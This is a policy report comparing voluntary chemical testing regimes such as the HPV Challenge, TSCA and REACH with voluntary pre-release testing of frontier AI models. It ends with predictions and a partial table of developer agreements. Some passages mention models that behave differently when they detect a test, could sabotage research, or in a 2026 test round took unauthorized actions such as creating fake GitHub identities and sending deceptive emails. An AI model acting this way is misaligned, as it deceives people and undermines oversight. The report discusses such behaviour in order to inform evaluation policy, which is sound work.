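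It is hard to separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, does this partly by using conditions at a company's other plants. In the working paper's example, pressure on Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership more worthwhile for the whole company without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana, so a change in pollution there would be due to membership. This reasoning fails if companies respond to pressure in one place by moving dirty production to another, which would raise pollution in Louisiana whether or not the company had joined. A second method is based partly on which companies belonged to the association before the program began. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce pollution than that it raised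 pollution by 15.9%.

The program may have done better on safety. Estimates for the same period suggest that membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method.

### Did outside checks help?

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by independent auditors, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. This should have made it harder to join and then do nothing. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

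This may be because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, so a company with high emissions could still pass. The threat of punishment was also weak. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, notes that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

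Regulation offers another explanation, unrelated to free-riding. According to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original program by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. If the law already required most of what the auditors looked for, certification could improve little, and non-members had to do much of the same work.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants and that an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. It also had fewer companies to watch than Responsible Care did, and regulation limited competition among them. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete much harder than regulated electricity suppliers did.

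## When did chemical testing become mandatory, and did that work?

The European Union made safety data a general condition of selling chemicals, old and new, when REACH took effect in 2007. The United States has never had such a general requirement. EPA has had the power to order tests on particular chemicals since 1977, but by 1984 it had not finished a single test rule, and Congress did not give it a quicker procedure until 2016. Mandatory rules brought in data on far more chemicals than voluntary programs had, but many of the required files also had gaps.

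### Negotiated tests and the 1984 ruling

TSCA set up a panel of government scientists, the Interagency Testing Committee, to pick chemicals for priority testing. EPA then had a year to start making a test rule for each chemical or publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA missed the first deadlines, and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued. According to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1980), the court directed EPA to propose rules for 18 chemicals. A further order in January 1981 gave the agency three years to clear its backlog.

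EPA cleared it partly by negotiating with companies. Its staff held public meetings 10 and 16 weeks after the committee named a chemical, and tried to agree on a testing plan with the manufacturers by week 24. EPA estimated that an agreement took 93 weeks to complete, compared with 158 for a test rule, and required a little over half as much staff time, according to GAO's *EPA's Efforts To Identify And Control Harmful Chemicals In Use* (1984).

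By the end of 1983, EPA had chosen agreements for 19 chemicals and proposed test rules for another 22, but it had not finalized any of the rules. The agreements had produced 124 studies in 1982 and 125 in 1983. EPA staff thought that under test rules they would have waited until about 1984 for the first studies. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of agreements, because EPA had dealt with the easiest chemicals first, as one of its officials told Congress.

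Under one agreement that went badly, an international consortium was running more than 80 tests on chlorinated paraffins, which are mainly flame retardants. In 1983 the consortium changed the order of two tests, which disrupted the schedule for several others. It did not tell EPA because the agreement did not require it to. Some tests fell 18 to 24 months behind. When EPA inspectors found that the laboratory had held raw results for months, the consortium refused to hand over the results, saying it had not yet reviewed them.

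The consortium delivered all the scheduled reports by December 1983, after EPA had accepted a new timetable. In September, it had notified EPA that two studies found significant environmental effects. This partly supports the chemical industry's argument that companies would keep a public promise because their credibility depended on it. But the companies largely controlled when EPA saw the results.

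NRDC sued again and won, although GAO had earlier advised that EPA had the authority to negotiate. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Duffy (1984) held that by accepting a testing plan, EPA had in effect decided that the chemical needed testing, and that Congress had intended such testing to go through formal rules. He objected that informal agreements bypassed several protections of a test rule, including penalties for companies that did not comply and prompt public notice of the results.

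NRDC wanted EPA to put the agreed tests into binding rules. It had not objected to the negotiations or the science. The judge told the two sides to work out a timetable for issuing the rules. He preferred negotiation to "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering".

Animal-welfare groups later tried a similar argument against the HPV Challenge. They lost in 2004, when a court found that EPA had not made, formally or in effect, the findings needed for a test rule on any of the program's chemicals. *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton, 2011) describes both cases. Together, the rulings meant that EPA could ask for voluntary tests on thousands of chemicals as long as it had not decided that any particular one needed them.

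### Agreements that EPA could enforce

The consent agreements that EPA introduced in 1986 kept the negotiations but added penalties. Anyone who had asked to take part could block a draft by explaining, in good faith and on time, why the testing was inadequate. A company's refusal to sign did not necessarily stop the others from going ahead.

Consent agreements left the free-rider problem in place because companies that signed had no right to recover costs from those that did not. A test rule, by contrast, covered every maker and gave the companies that did the testing a right to reimbursement. This may be one reason some makers of orphan chemicals told Denison they would prefer a test rule.

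Negotiating the agreements could also be slow. In April 2003, EPA opened talks on perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and related chemicals, noting that typical agreements often took less than a year. The parties were still meeting in late 2004. EPA's *Amendments to Enforceable Consent Agreement Procedural Rules* (2010) introduced a firm deadline for ending negotiations.

Test rules were slower still. Bergeson and colleagues counted four significant test rules that EPA had proposed since 1991. By early 2005, EPA had finished only one, which covered tests of how fast chemicals pass through skin. That rule took almost five years, and the number of chemicals it covered fell from 47 to 34. By March 2004, EPA had required tests by rule on about 120 chemicals. Companies had tested or were testing over 60 voluntarily, not counting the HPV Challenge and the children's program.

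### The fallback rule for orphans

To order tests on an orphan, EPA usually relied on its power over chemicals that companies make in large amounts and that reach many people. In 1990 a court sent back one such rule because EPA had not explained what it meant by "substantial" amounts and exposure. EPA responded in 1993 by setting thresholds. Production had to reach a million pounds a year. Exposure generally had to reach 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public, unless EPA could show a large release to the environment. An orphan could therefore go untested if its production fell below the threshold or if EPA could not show who came into contact with it.

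EPA proposed its first orphan rule in December 2000, for 37 chemicals. *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), the rule it issued more than five years later, covered only 17, and EPA later dropped one of those. Of the 20 chemicals removed before the rule was issued, seven had fallen below a volume of a million pounds a year, and companies had agreed to sponsor the other 13.

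Those 13 are some of the best evidence that a credible threat gets companies to volunteer. Companies had not sponsored any of the listed chemicals for about two years, then came forward for a third of them once EPA named the chemicals in a proposed rule. Some companies might have come forward anyway, since they had five years to do so.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle. EPA estimated that testing would cost an average of $237,000 per chemical. Spread over 15 years, this was less than 1% of sales revenue for 12 of the 16 chemicals with known prices.

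EPA also used its powers to collect information on the remaining orphans. In late 2004 the Interagency Testing Committee recommended compulsory reporting for 276 of them. Chemical Processing's *Voluntary action might head off additional regulatory measures* advised companies to consider their options before EPA acted, since sponsored chemicals would be exempt from further rules of this kind. In August 2006, EPA's *Preliminary Assessment Information Reporting; Addition of Certain Chemicals* (2006) required certain makers to report how much they produced, what it was used for and who was exposed. A companion rule, *Health and Safety Data Reporting; Addition of Certain Chemicals* (2006), covered unpublished safety studies.

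EPA completed later test rules faster. It proposed the second in July 2008, for 19 chemicals, and finished it in January 2011. It proposed the third in February 2010, for 29 chemicals, and finished it 20 months later, for 15. EPA (2011) explained that 12 of the 14 chemicals it left out no longer met the thresholds for production, exposure or release. Another already had adequate data, and EPA postponed a decision on the last.

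The last proposal, EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2011), came in October 2011 and covered 45 chemicals, five of which had lost their sponsors. It would have required tests on 23. EPA could not show enough exposure to require tests on the other 22, so it proposed that companies notify it at least 90 days before putting one of them in a consumer product or using it in a way likely to expose 1,000 or more workers at one company. This was a sensible way to close the loophole, but EPA appears never to have made the rule final. EPA's *Seventy-Third Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2014) shows that 45 orphan chemicals, including creosote and the explosive RDX, were still on the committee's priority list in November 2013.

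### Most orphans were never tested

The 2011 proposal included a final accounting of the HPV Challenge's original list. EPA counted 508 orphans, a larger number than Denison's 265 in 2007, partly because he had already excluded many chemicals whose production had fallen:

| What happened to the orphan | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Production fell below a million pounds a year | 405 | 80% |
| EPA included it in one of the first three test rules or received adequate data another way | 63 | 12% |
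| EPA included it in the unfinished 2011 proposal | 40 | 8% |

EPA, then, dropped most orphans after companies reported making less of them. Lower production probably reduced exposure, but it did not show whether the chemicals were safe, and production could rise again. In *No orphan left behind*, Denison and Tracy also doubted the production figures because companies reported them infrequently. They wanted EPA to require notice before companies expanded production or use of any chemical the agency had dropped.

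The data from the rules came late. In EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Federal Register Notices*, the first notice specifically announcing test data on HPV chemicals dates from June 2011, five years after the first orphan rule and more than twelve years after the HPV Challenge began.

The rules also did nothing about sponsors that had not kept their promises, except for the five chemicals whose sponsorships were withdrawn. In 2012, Denison and Tracy asked EPA to issue test rules for sponsored chemicals that still lacked basic data.

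### REACH: no data, no market

REACH required companies to provide data from the start. Article 5 of the regulation, headed "No data, no market", forbids a company to make or sell a substance that must be registered until the company has registered it. Registration is generally required from one tonne a year, and higher tonnages require more data.

Companies could keep selling existing chemicals while they prepared their files. They had until late 2010 to register those they made or imported at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, until mid-2013 for 100 tonnes, and until mid-2018 for one tonne. Some of the most hazardous substances had to meet the first deadline at lower tonnages. Makers of the same substance had to share data from animal tests and split the cost, so none could wait for a competitor to pay.

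By REACH's 2018 deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. The voluntary HPV Challenge had final data on 959 of its listed chemicals in 2007. These counts exaggerate the difference in new knowledge, because REACH requires much less data on low-tonnage substances and also accepts old studies and read-across from similar chemicals. But the mandate was far more effective at getting companies to submit something by a fixed date.

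The mandate was less effective at making companies submit good data. In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Federal Environment Agency published a screening of more than 1,800 files on substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They found that 58% of the files failed at least one of the data requirements they examined.

One failure was enough to count toward the 58%, so the figure is not the share of data that were missing. It could be too low, because the reviewers could not settle many cases in which a company had used read-across or argued that a test was unnecessary. The German percentage is much higher than the 30% of HPV Challenge data sets in which EPA found gaps, but REACH requires more tests at this tonnage, so the difference does not show that volunteers did better work.

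The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the registration system, found similar problems. In 2018 it checked nearly 300 files and asked for more information on about three-quarters of them. The agency tends to pick files that look weak, so its results are a weaker guide to the average file than the German screening.

One reason is that the agency checked every file for completeness but few for quality. The law originally required it to examine only 5% in depth, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. A company could therefore get its registration number with a poorly justified estimate and expect to keep selling for years before anyone questioned the estimate. Still, when the agency finds a gap, it can order the missing test and set a deadline, whereas EPA could only ask its HPV sponsors to do more.

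### Compulsory reporting on nanomaterials

Since 2013, France has required companies to declare each year any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in quantities of 100 grams or more. In the first year, about 670 organizations filed more than 3,400 declarations, far more than the voluntary British and American schemes had attracted. The French total includes distributors, and several companies could declare the same material, so it exaggerates the difference in coverage. But the legal requirement clearly solved most of the nonresponse problem.

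EPA issued its own reporting rule in January 2017, nine years after launching its voluntary program. Companies had to report once on the nanomaterials they already made, and to report certain new ones before making them. Neither country's rule required new toxicity tests, so compulsory reporting did little to reduce the shortage of safety studies.

### Test orders after 2016

The 2016 amendments to TSCA let EPA order a company to test a chemical without a full rulemaking. EPA no longer has to show first that the chemical may be dangerous or that many people are exposed to it, though it must explain why it needs the data. This removed much of the Catch-22 that Denison had complained about. The amendments also required EPA to evaluate the risks of existing chemicals on a schedule.

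EPA used the new power slowly. It chose 20 chemicals for evaluation in December 2019 and, as EPA reports, ordered tests on nine of them. Those orders went out in January 2021, less than two years before the evaluations were due. EPA finished none of the 20 evaluations on time, even with the six-month extension the law allows. The late test orders were one cause, and a shortage of staff for the agency's new duties was another.

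Companies could also challenge the orders in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an order for a bird reproduction study on the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane, because EPA had justified it partly with material it had not made public. EPA had first proposed a test rule covering this chemical in 1996, almost three decades before the ruling, and replaced it with a consent agreement in 2000.

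In 2026, EPA can use test rules, test orders or consent agreements to get chemicals tested, but a US company still does not need a standard set of test data to keep an existing chemical on the market. In November 2025, EPA proposed exemptions from one of its largest data requests, which covers companies that have made or imported PFAS (a large family of long-lasting chemicals) since 2011. EPA said the exemptions would reduce unnecessary or duplicative reporting.

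REACH still requires registration before sale. The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise the law but had postponed its proposal several times by the end of 2025.

### Did the voluntary programs delay the mandates?

A company's promise to sponsor a chemical could postpone a binding requirement for years. EPA took 13 chemicals out of its first orphan rule because companies had promised to sponsor them, and it did not plan rules for chemicals in the industry's international program unless the sponsors did not keep their promises.

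The HPV Challenge is much less likely to have held back a general mandate. EPA had struggled to finish test rules long before 1998, even for chemicals not covered by voluntary agreements. In 1983 it blamed the delays on a staff shortage, which arose because it had moved staff to meet court deadlines. Its first orphan rule took five years and covered 17 chemicals, so EPA could not have written such rules for the 1,858 sponsored chemicals in any reasonable time. Unless Congress changed the law, the alternative to the HPV Challenge was probably very little testing.

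The programs supplied some evidence for stronger rules by showing which chemicals lacked data and which companies would not cooperate. But Congress did not amend TSCA until five years after the Inspector General's report on the children's program.

The argument that a voluntary program caused harmful delay is strongest for nanomaterials. EPA could require companies to report what they already knew about these materials without first proving that the materials were dangerous. It could therefore have started on a compulsory rule when its advisers urged it to, instead of running the voluntary program first.

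## How do AI models differ from chemicals as things to test?

AI models differ from chemicals in ways that should make companies more willing to sign up for testing but leave more gaps in the results. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, and governments want to know what their models can do. But evaluators agree on few tests, and the models keep changing and may be only weeks from their next release.

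### Getting developers to agree

Several companies often made the same chemical, so each could wait for another to pay for the tests. A frontier model normally has one developer, and rivals can't use its test results to show that their own models are safe, so developers gain nothing by waiting for each other's results. The developer is also easy to identify, which was not always true of the companies behind orphan chemicals. These differences should raise sign-up, although developers still share a reputation and the benefit of avoiding regulation, so some may leave testing to others. But if a developer refuses, no other company can sponsor the model in its place.

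There are also far fewer AI companies to persuade, so any that stay out are easy to notice. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms producing frontier systems at five to ten, compared with several hundred companies in the HPV Challenge. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories to the Accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

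This advantage may not last. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that cheaper training methods could let many smaller organizations, with less money and staff for testing, build or modify powerful models.

Governments also have an operational reason to ask for AI tests. EPA wanted chemical data so that it and the public could judge risks, but had no operational use for a fish toxicity test. A security agency that learns early how well a model can hack can prepare its defenses, and may want to use the model itself. Developers may want the goodwill of a large customer. These incentives should raise sign-up further and speed up the tests, but mainly for capabilities that interest security agencies. A model's tendency to give bad medical advice, for instance, might get much less attention.

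### Results that expire

A chemical's structure doesn't change, so a sound fish test from 1975 still applies to it. Sponsors in the HPV Challenge relied on this when they submitted old studies, but a developer with a new model has no old studies of it to submit.

The developer may not have a fixed product to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which does better on many tasks when it has more computing time per question, so a test that allows too little time will underestimate its abilities. Developers and their customers also connect models to software tools, train them further and change their safeguards, and any of these changes can alter the risk.

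Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes make it harder to pool evidence. A drug regulator can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but people using one AI model may have different versions of it, with different tools attached.

Suppose a developer releases one major model and four updates in a year, and submits only the major model for outside testing. The developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested its main model, but this makes coverage look better than it is, because they tested only one of the five versions people used.

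Retesting everything after each small change would be wasteful, so developers will probably use something like read-across, arguing that an update closely resembles the version already tested. Read-across is riskier when capabilities jump. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later.

Some argue that AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, and often focus on their procedures, because a legal definition based on the model soon goes out of date. Such laws would cope better with constant change. But the Responsible Care audits did not noticeably reduce emissions, which suggests that relying on procedures alone may not be enough.

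Developers can also use a model themselves long before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares this with EPA's rules for new chemicals. A company can make small quantities for research without notifying EPA, but it must review what it knows about the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the chemical. To try the chemical out with a few customers, it must apply to EPA and state the maximum quantity, the number of people exposed and the length of the trial.

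*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that developers evaluate models before using them internally and limit who has access. A model could do harm inside the company before its public release, for example by sabotaging research, and an evaluation that ends the day before release would come too late to prevent it.

### No base set

OECD members had agreed on a list of chemical tests eight years before the HPV Challenge began. AI evaluators have no equally settled list, which will probably lower the quality of voluntary results and make gaps harder to spot.

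One difficulty in testing AI models is knowing what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with drugs, where regulators know that liver damage is a common danger and have established ways to measure it. Evaluators often red-team AI models, which means they deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior, but they tend to study only dangers that someone has already imagined. Similarly, banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

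An AI test may also be further removed from the harm than a chemical test. In a repeated-dose study, researchers look for damage in an animal. A capability test shows what a model can do, but evaluators still have to judge whether anyone would use that ability to hurt people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes this difference but adds that other industries have also had to trace complicated chains of harm.

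A developer can train a model on published test questions, even by accident, while a company can't train a chemical to pass the Ames test. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Publishing the base set of chemical tests in advance did no harm, but an AI test can lose its value once its questions are public.

Keeping the test questions secret helps, though perhaps not always. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator withheld its questions and their weights, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it does not show how real developers behave. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the list of hazards and the methods but not the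 questions, so that readers could still check for gaps.

### Less time and more secrecy

Sponsors in the HPV Challenge had about six years to deliver their data, whereas AI developers release new models weeks or months apart. Many AI tests are quick because they run on computers, but skilled people may need weeks to find the weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

A month's delay barely reduces the usefulness of chemical data, but an AI report that is a month late may describe a model that millions of people already use and that its developer is about to replace. A developer facing a rival's upcoming release is more likely to cut testing short than to wait. Delays in AI testing are therefore likely to be much shorter than in the chemical programs, but they will matter more.

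Promising to finish the tests after release is a poor solution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior policy director at Microsoft, said in the company's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that drug studies after approval don't always happen even when regulators require them. She blamed regulators' limited resources and weak incentives once a drug is on sale. An AI developer that has volunteered to test would presumably feel even less pressure.

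Evaluators also have good reason to withhold some AI test results, at least for a time, because a detailed account of how they got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for chemicals, since knowing that a solvent kills fish is little help to an attacker.

Deckard describes how cybersecurity researchers handle this problem. They report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it, and some companies pay them for this. AI evaluators could also report flaws privately, then publish how serious they were without explaining how to exploit them. However, a developer could cite security to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the security concern was real. This should make voluntary AI tests less credible than chemical data that anyone can inspect.

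### What other comparisons add

Many writers compare AI with products that need government approval before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) takes the FDA as a model because the agency requires more tests for riskier and more novel products. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds the aviation and nuclear regulators, and considers requiring approval before a developer trains a model, releases its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or lets customers use it online.

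Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They list the conditions that make drug approval workable and find that frontier AI did not clearly meet most of them in 2024. Industrial chemicals fall somewhere in between:

| Condition | Drugs | Industrial chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to test | The molecule | The molecule, though nanoscale forms complicate this | Unclear, because further training and tools change the model |
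| Known companies | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, for now |
| Tests for known harms | Well developed | The base set, which is only a first screen | Still developing |
| Government can see the tests | Yes, because companies must register drugs before studying them in people | Partly, because companies generally need not report reassuring results | Partly, because developers' documentation is inconsistent |
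| Hard to develop in secret | Yes | No, because small-scale research needs no notice | Uncertain, though large training runs use a great deal of computing power |

A drug company has to return to the FDA with its next product, so it has a strong incentive to behave well. AI developers return to government testers even more often, but in a voluntary program the testers can't block a model's release.

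Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies by outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. It found that strict testing before sale gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and banking, testing is more a way of learning about changing risks than a condition of approval.

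Microsoft regards nanoscience and genome editing as especially instructive because, like AI, they have many uses and the risk depends on the use. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Dionne describes nanomaterials in products as different as drugs, batteries and food packaging. Testing the material alone can't cover all these uses. Microsoft has an interest in this argument, since it sells AI systems and testing each use would move some of the work to its customers, but the argument is sound. Nanomaterials are also a discouraging precedent for voluntary testing, because EPA found few companies willing to take part in new tests.

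The experts told Microsoft that early choices about testing are hard to reverse. Carpenter (2024) suggested in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI rules may be easier to reverse than most. The chemical record supports the experts, because Congress took 40 years to fix the testing provisions of TSCA.

Fewer writers compare AI with chemicals directly. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* suggests borrowing REACH's rules on registration and data sharing for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition, where several companies might need the same data. Sharing would work less well for frontier models, since each has its own test results.

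The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues for learning from environmental health more broadly. Its main example is PFAS. Around 1961, DuPont's toxicologists noticed that low doses of the chemicals seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and they later found evidence linking them to birth defects and cancer. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS spread into clothing, food packaging and water. The case shows why a developer's own tests need outside scrutiny, though one case can't show how common such behavior is.

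The essay also draws on a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, known as the Red Book, which separated the scientific question of how dangerous something is from the policy question of how much danger to accept. Even the scientific part depends on assumptions. If nobody has measured the effect of a very low dose of radiation, one scientist may assume a small risk and another none, and their estimates can differ enormously. Similarly, AI evaluators must decide how many attempts a model gets at a task, and a developer that makes this choice can influence the result without falsifying anything. The essay concedes that the number of AI models keeps growing and that small changes can affect their safety, whereas the number of chemicals is fairly limited.

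### Can a test predict what a model will do?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give the best reason to reject the comparison altogether. They argue that a product test is useful only if a causal theory links the result to how the product will behave later. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. In drug trials, theories about how the body absorbs a drug help researchers choose suitable patients.

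Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers to pick up any pattern that helps, so evaluators don't know which features of a question determine the answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine testing a talking toy to see whether it refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to include the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing requests that include it. It might then give bomb-making instructions to a child whose request doesn't include the word. A larger test might not solve the problem, because it could contain other accidental patterns.

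This objection is strong against using a test to declare a model safe, but weaker against testing in general. Toxicologists also work with incomplete theories, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. Evaluators can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use by testing a random sample of real requests, without knowing why it fails, but this estimate doesn't cover new uses or determined attackers.

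Tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a realistic practice network, evaluators know it can, but if it fails, someone with better tools or more time might still get it to succeed.

More importantly, the objection has little bearing on how companies behave. Whether a developer joins a program, delivers on time or refuses a harder test depends mainly on what it stands to gain or lose. The record of chemical testing programs can therefore help predict participation and delay, even if AI tests are less reliable than toxicity tests. But if experts can't agree on which tests are adequate, developers can more easily choose tests that favor them, and governments will have more trouble deciding which tests to require.

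*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The US began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders supported the 1926 law that introduced some compulsory certification, believing it would help them grow. AI developers might support mandates for the same reason, before a serious incident occurs.

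### Six predictions

The record of chemical testing, adjusted for these differences, suggests six predictions about AI testing while it remains voluntary. The exact thresholds are judgments, but events could prove each prediction wrong.

1. At least 80% of the leading US developers will agree to let a government body test their models before release. Companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals in the HPV Challenge, and AI has fewer companies to persuade. Among smaller developers and those in other countries, the share will be below half.

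2. Outside evaluators will test fewer than two-thirds of each year's new frontier models before release. They will test for hacking and weapons risks at least twice as often as for harm to ordinary users, and most updates will get no new outside test.

3. At least one leading developer that has signed up will refuse a more demanding request, such as several more weeks of testing or deeper access to the model, or will release a model without the test. It will probably stay in the program officially. In the children's program, sponsors carried out none of the harder tests that EPA requested, though some were withdrawing their chemicals.

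4. Testing will rarely postpone a release. Evaluators will usually have less than a month with a model beforehand, and at least a quarter of the outside reports that developers or evaluators promise to publish will appear after the release or not at all.

5. When independent reviewers compare developers' own test reports with a fixed checklist, at least 30% of the reports will lack information needed to judge an important safety test. EPA found gaps in about 30% of the final HPV data sets it reviewed, and those sponsors had an agreed list to follow.

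6. The United States will not have a federal law by the end of 2028 requiring every frontier model to undergo a fixed set of tests before release, unless an AI accident or AI-assisted attack first kills at least 100 people. Rules that make developers report their own tests will come sooner. This prediction could fail if the White House moves quickly, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it is considering making the Accord binding.

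## Which AI developers submit models for testing before release?

By June 2026, five of the six major US developers of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta) had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of a New York Times story. That is 83%, close to the 88% of listed chemicals that companies sponsored in the HPV Challenge, though one figure counts companies and the other counts chemicals. Both figures measure promises, and the number of models that CAISI tested before release is not public.

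### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

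The agreements cover testing before release, often on model versions with weakened safeguards, as well as later assessment and joint research. CAISI's tests mainly concern hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

NIST did not announce how many models each company must submit or whether a company can hold one back. Sponsors in the HPV Challenge, by contrast, made public promises about named chemicals, so anyone could later check whether they had kept those promises.

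### British and private testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks for similar dangers. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. On the day of CAISI's announcement, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand AI-related harm. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI agreed to British testing too, but this is less certain because UK AISI named only Microsoft.

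The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by the time of its first trends report, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and it later rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested for hacking.

One round of tests in July 2026 shows how much access the institute gets. Its staff connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the internet and switched off key filters against hacking. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive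 emails. Chemical laboratories can also have accidents, but a chemical being tested can't contact people outside the laboratory.

Developers also hire or invite private testers. For one developer, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers, including CAISI and UK AISI. SecureBio looked for biological risks, and Pattern Labs tested the model's ability to attack networks. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage work, and Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behavior. Only Microsoft's testers included harm to users' mental and social well-being in their testing.

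Perhaps few developers match that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a wide variety of outside testers. The institute advocates stricter AI rules, but it has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI.

Meta also uses private testers. The security company Irregular tested Meta's Muse Spark on hacking challenges and found that it could carry out individual techniques but not a complete attack (*Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Irregular did not report whether it ran these tests before Meta released the model in April 2026.

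### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a single page with four main commitments. The following list is based on Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*:

- The company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- It gives its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems.
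- It has independent outsiders audit its work.
- An independent committee of its board reviews internal reports on the controls.

None of the Accord's four commitments requires a developer to give a government tester a model before release. A company could keep all four without ever dealing with CAISI, so signing the Accord is poor evidence that a developer submits its models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord. Later documents list xAI as SpaceX, which owns it (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the text. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it set no penalties or timetable.

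### Counting the participants

The table shows which companies have publicly known arrangements. "None known" means that no agreement appears in the announcements and news reports cited here, though a confidential one may exist. The table omits private testers because developers hire them separately and nobody keeps an official list.

| Developer | CAISI agreement | UK AISI | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
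| OpenAI | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Agreement | Signed |
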